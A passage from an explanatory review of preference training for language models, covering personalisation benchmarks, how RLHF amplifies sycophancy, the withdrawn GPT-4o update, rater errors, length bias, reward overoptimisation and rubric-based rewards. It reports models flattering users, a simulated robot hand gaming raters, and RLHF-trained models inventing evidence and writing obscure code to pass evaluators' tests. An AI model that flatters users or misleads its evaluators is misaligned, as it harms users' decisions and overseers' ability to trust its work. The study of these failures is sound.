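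The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history. On a subset of 200 questions about changed preferences, the newer Gemini 4 scored 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 11 and 22 points, respectively.

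It isn't clear that an assistant should make these inferences so readily. Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people before and after events they had planned, and only 17.5% of the events changed several related preferences substantially, but 59% of the benchmark's questions involve a changed preference. In most of the histories, later conversations express the new preference, so the models had evidence besides the event. Still, the test doesn't let the models ask the user, which may often be the best response when someone's life has just changed.

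Few studies directly compare SFT and preference tuning for personalisation. *GRAVITY* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic data about users' interests, values and personalities, and DPO did better than SFT with GPT-4o as the judge. But the SFT examples were statements about what a user would probably choose, while DPO learned from pairs of responses, so the two methods differed in their training data as well as their objective. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that preference tuning can improve the training objective while making personalised answers worse. The risk is greater when the pairs compare different users or are built automatically, because superficial differences in style can then outweigh what the user wanted.

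## When do raters reward agreement instead of help?

Users know what they meant better than any rater does, but they aren't necessarily good judges of answers that flatter them. Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with a user when the assistant should correct or disagree with them. An assistant may praise a weak poem because the user wrote it, or drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found such behaviour in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

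Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so rankings are an obvious suspect.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose a user asks a model whether the figures in her business plan add up, and they don't. The starting model answers honestly 80% of the time and congratulates her on a sound plan the other 20%. Raters who see both answers prefer the flattering one 60% of the time.

As in the football example, a 60% preference for the flattering answer means a reward gap of about 0.4, so RLHF multiplies that answer's odds by e^(0.4/β). With β at 1, its share rises from 20% to 27%. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 94%. The table shows its share at other preference levels.

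| Raters who prefer the flattering answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 45% | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| 55% | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

With β at 0.1, if the share of raters who prefer flattery rises from 45% to 55%, the share of the model's responses that flatter this user rises from 3% to 65%.

The other methods give different results with the same raters. SFT on demonstrations with this mix of answers would leave flattery at 20%. If developers drew pairs from the starting model and ran SFT on the winners, flattery would rise only to 23%. With best-of-n, the size of the gap doesn't matter. If the reward model scores the flattering answer even slightly higher, best-of-n returns it whenever it is among the samples. The chance of that is 59% with four samples and 97% with sixteen.

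### When training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the general case, since real answers aren't limited to two versions with fixed scores. They ask whether RLHF makes a model endorse a false belief revealed in the user's prompt more often than the starting model did.

Let g be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the exact solution to the RLHF objective, they prove that

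change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, here across answers sampled from the starting model. Z is the average of e^(r/β) over those answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the starting model already gives, agreeing goes with a higher value of e^(r/β). If s is the starting share of agreeing answers, the right-hand side becomes

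s(1 − s)(A − C) / Z

where A is the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing answers and C is the average among the rest. In the business plan example with β at 1, s is 0.2, A is 1.5, C is 1 and Z is 1.1. That gives a rise of 0.073, from 20% to 27%.

If training pushes only gently (a high β), agreement grows when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. When training pushes harder, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. Agreement has the lower average, 0.3, and with β at 10 its share falls from 20% to 19%. With β at 0.5, the charming answers become so much more common that agreement rises to 58%. A developer who tested only the model trained with β at 10 would conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

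Shapira and colleagues also point out that the factor s(1 − s) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, which would leave little to amplify. This offers less protection when β is low. With β at 0.1 and raters who preferred flattery 60% of the time, a model that started out flattering the user 1% of the time would end up doing so 37% of the time.

They then trace the reward gap to the rankings. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in average reward has the same sign as the average log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. Raters can therefore choose agreement most of the time without giving it the higher average reward. If they chose agreement 60% of the time in nine-tenths of these pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they would choose it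 54% of the time overall, but the average log odds would favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n made an SFT model more sycophantic as n grew, while on the rest it made the model less sycophantic.

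Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They ask for the smallest change to ordinary RLHF that keeps the model from agreeing more than it did at the start, and prove that the answer is

λ = β log(A / C), or zero if that is negative

In the business plan example, the penalty λ is 0.4 at every β. It cancels the gap that raters introduced and returns flattery to 20%. The original 20% remains because the correction is only guaranteed to keep training from making flattery worse. The correction also requires a way to detect, during training, when a user holds a false belief and an answer endorses it. The model may learn to evade detection, for example by implying agreement without stating it. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with the correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy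 under best-of-n.

### What the rankings reward

The theorem shows what a bias in the rankings would do, and Sharma and colleagues looked for one in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

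Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although not always the best. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But with β at 0.1, even a 56% preference would raise the model's probability of giving the flattering answer in the example from 20% to 74%, provided raters didn't penalize it for being false.

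How often a reward model scores a sycophantic reply above a truthful one depends on how the truthful reply is written. Sharma and colleagues presented 266 common misconceptions as user messages and scored replies with the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human comparisons. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096.

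Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what the user liked and repeated the user's mistakes. But best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made an earlier Claude model repeat users' mistakes less often. These results are consistent with a reward that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

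Users are often right, so counting every agreeable answer as sycophantic would overstate the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded both the user's claim and the answer in 41,783 instances from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose answers as if the requests were their own. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared two models and voted. In Community Alignment, which was built to study differences in values, people in five countries chose among four answers.

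Their measure is the chance that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the chance that it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
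| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Many of the largest gaps are for valid claims, where agreement is the right answer. But when Chatbot Arena's users made a moral claim that the grader judged invalid, they leaned towards the more agreeable answer more strongly than on any other kind of claim in the table. Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly towards the less agreeable one.

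Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these gaps weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement. The evidence supports that conclusion, but small gaps aren't very reassuring. Ties lower the overall figures. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time. A reward model may also learn to reward agreement with valid claims and then reward agreement with invalid ones too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the rankings to test it.

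One explanation for the Chatbot Arena result is that people were judging answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rankings will favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also ranks the answers, because that person holds any misconceptions the prompt expresses. If so, the raters who know best what a request meant are also more likely to reward agreement with its mistakes. The conjecture is untested, and the three datasets differ in many other ways, including the models that wrote the answers.

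### Is the flaw in the method or in the data?

Cheng (2026) is much more pessimistic in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*. Cheng argues that what makes an answer better depends on who is asking, what they know and what they will do with it, and that these factors interact. A choice between two answers compresses all of them into one bit. Agreement with the user is a simple feature that survives the compression, so models learn it instead of real quality. On this view, no amount of preference data can fix the problem, because it lies in the structure of the signal. Cheng would have raters say what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better, reasoning that errors are separate, checkable and finite in number.

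Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly, and they still find a bias toward agreement. Collecting more rankings from the same people in the same way would only measure their bias more precisely.

But the argument doesn't show that different rankings would have the same fault. The direction of the drift depends on the sign of the gap, and on invalid moral claims the sign differs between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, even though both consist of ordinary choices between answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest changing who ranks and balancing the data, so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correction. Asking raters what is wrong with an answer also depends on their being able to tell, since someone who shares the user's misconception won't mark it as an error or vote against it. Cheng offers no experiments,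 and accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions.

Cheng also presents Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, as a template for avoiding sycophancy, but written criteria can also encourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They didn't mention sycophancy in their request, but under the instructions for social harmony, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

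In one experiment, copies of Llama 3.2 3B were trained with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps, using a language model as the judge. For each of 20 values, one copy was rewarded for expressing the value and another for expressing its opposite. Copies rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for copies rewarded for the opposites and 37.9% for a copy with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups grew steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95, and rewarding the value produced the higher rate for all 20 values.

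The effect is modest, and the researchers chose those values because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the difference went in both directions. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can introduce pressure to agree without a human rater, but not how often that happens in commercial training.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

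OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety, and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

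A made-up example shows how such a change in balance could matter. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer to the business plan question 0.4 points higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.6 points higher. If the main signal gets 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.2 overall, and with β at 0.1 the model flatters 3% of the time. If the scores stay the same but the two signals get equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and the model flatters 40% of the time.

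OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning:

- Scores on its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- None of the evaluations that decided on releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

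The company released the model because of positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. The trial had little chance of catching the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measured much the same user reactions as the new reward signal.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post published the next day, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later post, it added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and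 give more weight to expert testers' impressions.

OpenAI is explaining its own mistake here, and it describes its view of the causes as an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. If correct, the account is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning itself, because the same training had kept sycophancy down while the main signal dominated.

### Advice that people like

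A sycophantic model that users enjoy might be harmless if it also gave them good advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,604 people in two experiments on personal conflicts.

Researchers first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all from writers whom readers had voted to be in the wrong. On average, the models told these writers they were not in the wrong 51% of the time.

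In the first experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an AI reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that researchers had set to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. All ratings used seven-point scales.

| Effect of the sycophantic model | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
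|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects held across personality types and attitudes to AI. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain the results.

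The evidence that this advice served people worse is stronger for the imagined disputes, where a large group of readers had agreed on who was at fault. For the real disputes, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, not what they did.

Even so, rankings and thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback collect the same kind of judgment as these quality ratings. A person who leaves a conversation more certain that she was right will probably rate it well, and her rating won't show that she didn't apologize. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little incentive to correct this, because users' preference for agreement also brings them back.

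Personal details can help a model work out what a user wants, but they can also make it more likely to tell her what she would like to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message designed to invite false agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

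### How much of this starts with supervised training?

Models learn to copy whatever agreement is in their SFT demonstrations and in the ordinary writing used for pretraining. Sharma and colleagues noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers after pretraining, SFT, and preference tuning with DPO or a close variant.

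| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pressure | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates or spares the user in personal matters | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. In all nine, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's. In personal matters, nearly all of the increase over the pretrained model was already present after SFT.

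Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how strongly each training example activated that direction. SFT examples and preference examples scored about the same on average in two of the three model families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT data, often built around personas.

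Different kinds of sycophancy seem to arise at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Pretrained models already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong, which resembles using evidence. Pretrained models largely did not give up a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason, but every later version showed this behaviour.

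This second behaviour was already present after SFT, so rankings aren't necessary to produce it. Yao and colleagues found that preference tuning with DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* helps to explain the variation. It found that, on questions OLMo 3 had first answered correctly, the model's rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. In half of the DPO preference pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a small one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in under pressure. Training on those pairs alone raised OLMo 3's rate to 35%, while training on them with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

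The pairs contained no visible examples of a model giving in to a user, so the sycophancy must have come from subtler differences between the two models' answers. SFT on the same preferred answers, without the rejected ones, produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy, so training on the contrast passed on more of it than imitation did. In Tülu 3, whose original pairs came from a wider mix of models, DPO slightly reduced how often the model gave up correct answers under pressure, as Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues also found.

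Preference tuning can therefore add to or reduce the sycophancy left after SFT, depending on which answers are preferred in the pairs. But the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pairs came from models, and any judge was a GPT model, so we can't infer much from these results about how much sycophancy human rankings would have added at the same stage. The supervised data isn't independent of preference tuning. Yang and colleagues point out that much of it consists of answers from commercial models that had already been through preference tuning, so some of the agreement that models learn from SFT may have begun with someone's rankings.

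## When do raters miss errors or reward appearance?

Raters who don't want to be flattered can still pick the worse of two answers. Suppose a long summary of the post about the beach date says that the couple plan to swim, which the post rules out, and a short summary has no mistakes. If the rater overlooks the error and picks the long summary, the rater's judgement is wrong. If the rater correctly picks the short summary but the reward model still scores the long one higher, because longer summaries won most of its training comparisons, the error is in the reward model.

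More comparisons can correct a reward model that misreads its raters, but not the raters themselves.

### Looking right

An early case of rater error came from the same project as the simulated backflip. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters couldn't judge depth from the video, and the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

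Errors in text can be harder to see. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Contractors picked the best of four summaries 60,000 times. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The contractors preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

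Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. They found only supported statements in 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for an SFT model. They had told the contractors to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying.

But the researchers didn't think accuracy explained why human-written summaries lost so heavily. They suspected that some contractors were checking mainly for copying, which is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true. On Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the contractors' choice only 46% of the time. They agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and chance agreement would be 25%.

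Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their contractors. They answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback, and collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made quality easier to control. Copying then did poorly on Reddit, where Ziegler and colleagues' contractors had preferred the first three sentences of a post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. Copying still did well on news, but there the researchers generally agreed with the raters. The two projects also selected posts differently, so closer work with contractors may not explain the whole change.

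### Confident mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss factual errors. They told several models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, marked the errors they found. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

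| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which had the most errors by the researchers' count. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up online, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of answers. Their median earnings of over £13 an hour imply that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

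The sample had only about 60 answers per instruction, and the researchers knew what they were testing, so the exact error rates are uncertain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither problem easily explains such a large gap between the two groups of checkers.

Raters who give only an overall judgement may also put little weight on the errors they do notice. When other crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. Some assertive answers may have been better, so the correlation doesn't show how much the tone itself contributed. Still, these results weaken the argument that RLHF will stop a model from inventing facts, because that argument assumes raters notice inventions and mark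 them down.

### Training against hurried evaluators

Hosking and colleagues studied raters' judgements but didn't train a model on them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF, using 250 questions for each of two tasks.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

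The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One had learned from untimed human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

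| Task and reward | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The arrows run from before RLHF to after it. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.)

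RLHF raised the evaluators' approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the answers were right. The evaluators in the first row had an error rate above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3%, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

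When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. The reading results don't show whether the original judgements were mistaken or the reward models failed to capture them accurately. The programming task used no reward model, but the researchers deliberately built the evaluators' weakness into its reward. That reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

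Three minutes is also too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, so the reading task measures how well a model can persuade people who can't fully check its answer. This is common in practice, since people who vote on chatbot answers often spend only a minute or so on them. The task gives weaker evidence about raters who have hours to check.

### Better raters and assisted raters

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be careful. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant experience, did warm-up exercises and earned more for being right. On the reading task, a correct verdict paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. They also spent at least as long on answers written after RLHF as on those written before it. Expertise and motivation may therefore not be enough unless raters also have time to check.

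A model can also criticise an answer before the rater judges it. In the reading task, a critic might point out that a quoted statistic appears nowhere in the passage. The rater could then search for that figure instead of reading everything. But a critic can also raise false objections or miss the real mistake, so the rater has to decide whether to believe it. Wen and colleagues list several projects on critiques, debates between models and automatically written tests, and note that most didn't evaluate their methods on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

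They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the model trained with RLHF, their method did little better than guessing.

### When longer means better

A reward model can make errors that its raters don't. When small edits improved a summary, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as people preferred it (84.1%). But the model gave too much weight to length and undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter.

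Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much this can affect training. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with RLHF on three sets of comparisons, then grouped the answers from before and after RLHF by length. Any increase in reward within a group must come from something other than length.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

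reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer at the target length scores 1, and one half that length scores 0.5. Simulated judges compared the resulting models with the SFT models they started from.

| Comparisons | Average tokens, SFT → RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | RLHF's win rate | Win rate with the length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers, judged by people) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
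| Stack Exchange (technical answers, upvotes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations, synthetic preferences) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on answer length did about as well as a learned one. But the judges weren't simply picking the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues found that the longest of eight SFT answers to each WebGPT question averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They think the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

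The 2% figure is shaky because few WebGPT answers from before and after RLHF had similar lengths. When a higher KL penalty made the lengths more comparable, the share rose to 15%. WebGPT is also the only one of the three datasets in which people were asked to compare answers.

Raters favoured longer answers only slightly in their comparisons, but the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. This suggests that the reward model amplified the raters' preference for longer answers.

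Attempts to control length had mixed results:

- **Higher KL penalty.** On WebGPT, this cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the new model won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF.
- **Rescaled rewards.** Dividing rewards by their recent spread cut the average to 128 tokens on WebGPT with almost no loss of quality (49%), but the win rate fell to 41% on RLCD.
- **A penalty for each extra token.** Training failed on two of the three datasets.
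- **Comparisons balanced by length.** This removed the WebGPT reward model's preference for length, but its accuracy on new comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

Removing a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn anything better. In the last result, the model had apparently learned little besides the shortcut.

### Overoptimisation

Length is one example of a more general problem. A reward model's scores are only roughly right, and training favours answers with high scores, including those scored too highly. Pushing the score up eventually lowers real quality, which is known as overoptimisation.

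In Stiennon and colleagues' project, light training against an early reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made raters like them less. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

Measuring this curve precisely would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They treated its scores as the true quality of an answer, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on these labels. This design excludes rater error because the large model's scores are correct by definition. Any fall in true quality must come from the smaller models' errors in predicting those scores.

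Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true score, measured from its starting level, closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The constant a describes the early gains, and b how quickly overoptimisation eats into them. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and has lost all its gains at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

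Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n. The true score then peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per answer. The whole gain is lost at a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million samples, so few developers could overshoot that far by accident. Overshooting is easier in reinforcement learning, because without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

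Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. There was less overoptimisation with larger reward models and with those trained on more comparisons. Reward models of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the whole curve. Suppose the model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average would really be only 1 point better, on average, but a higher score would still predict a better answer. For quality to fall as scores rise, the reward model's errors must be more damaging among the answers it scores highest.

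The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but in these experiments it did no more than stopping training early would. For a given divergence from the starting model, the penalty did not raise the true score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Their simulated rater was also perfectly consistent, whereas real raters disagree with one another and sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments.

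Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Less is known about how the amount of preference data affects the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

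### Scoring answers against a rubric

Instead of asking which answer is better overall, developers can list what a good answer must contain and have a model check each item. The list is called a rubric or a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write rubrics for medical and scientific questions, usually with a reference answer to work from. In one version of the method, the reward is the weighted share of items that an answer satisfies:

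reward = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the answer satisfies item i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the item's weight.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting acidosis too fast is dangerous. A rater without medical training could easily prefer an answer that confidently works out 780 and stops there. Under the rubric, that answer loses points for missing the safe dose, the reason for a partial correction and the warning about overcorrection. With the researchers' weights, it still scores 51% if it meets every other criterion, which seems generous for a dangerous dose.

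Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which scores medical answers against rubrics written by physicians. A small OpenAI model was the judge during training.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
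| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

Using good answers to judge the model's own attempts worked much better than training the model to imitate expert answers. Most of the gain didn't require a rubric. Training with a judge that had only a reference answer reached 31.7%, and the rubric added about four points. The test may also favour rubrics, because it scores answers much as the training did.

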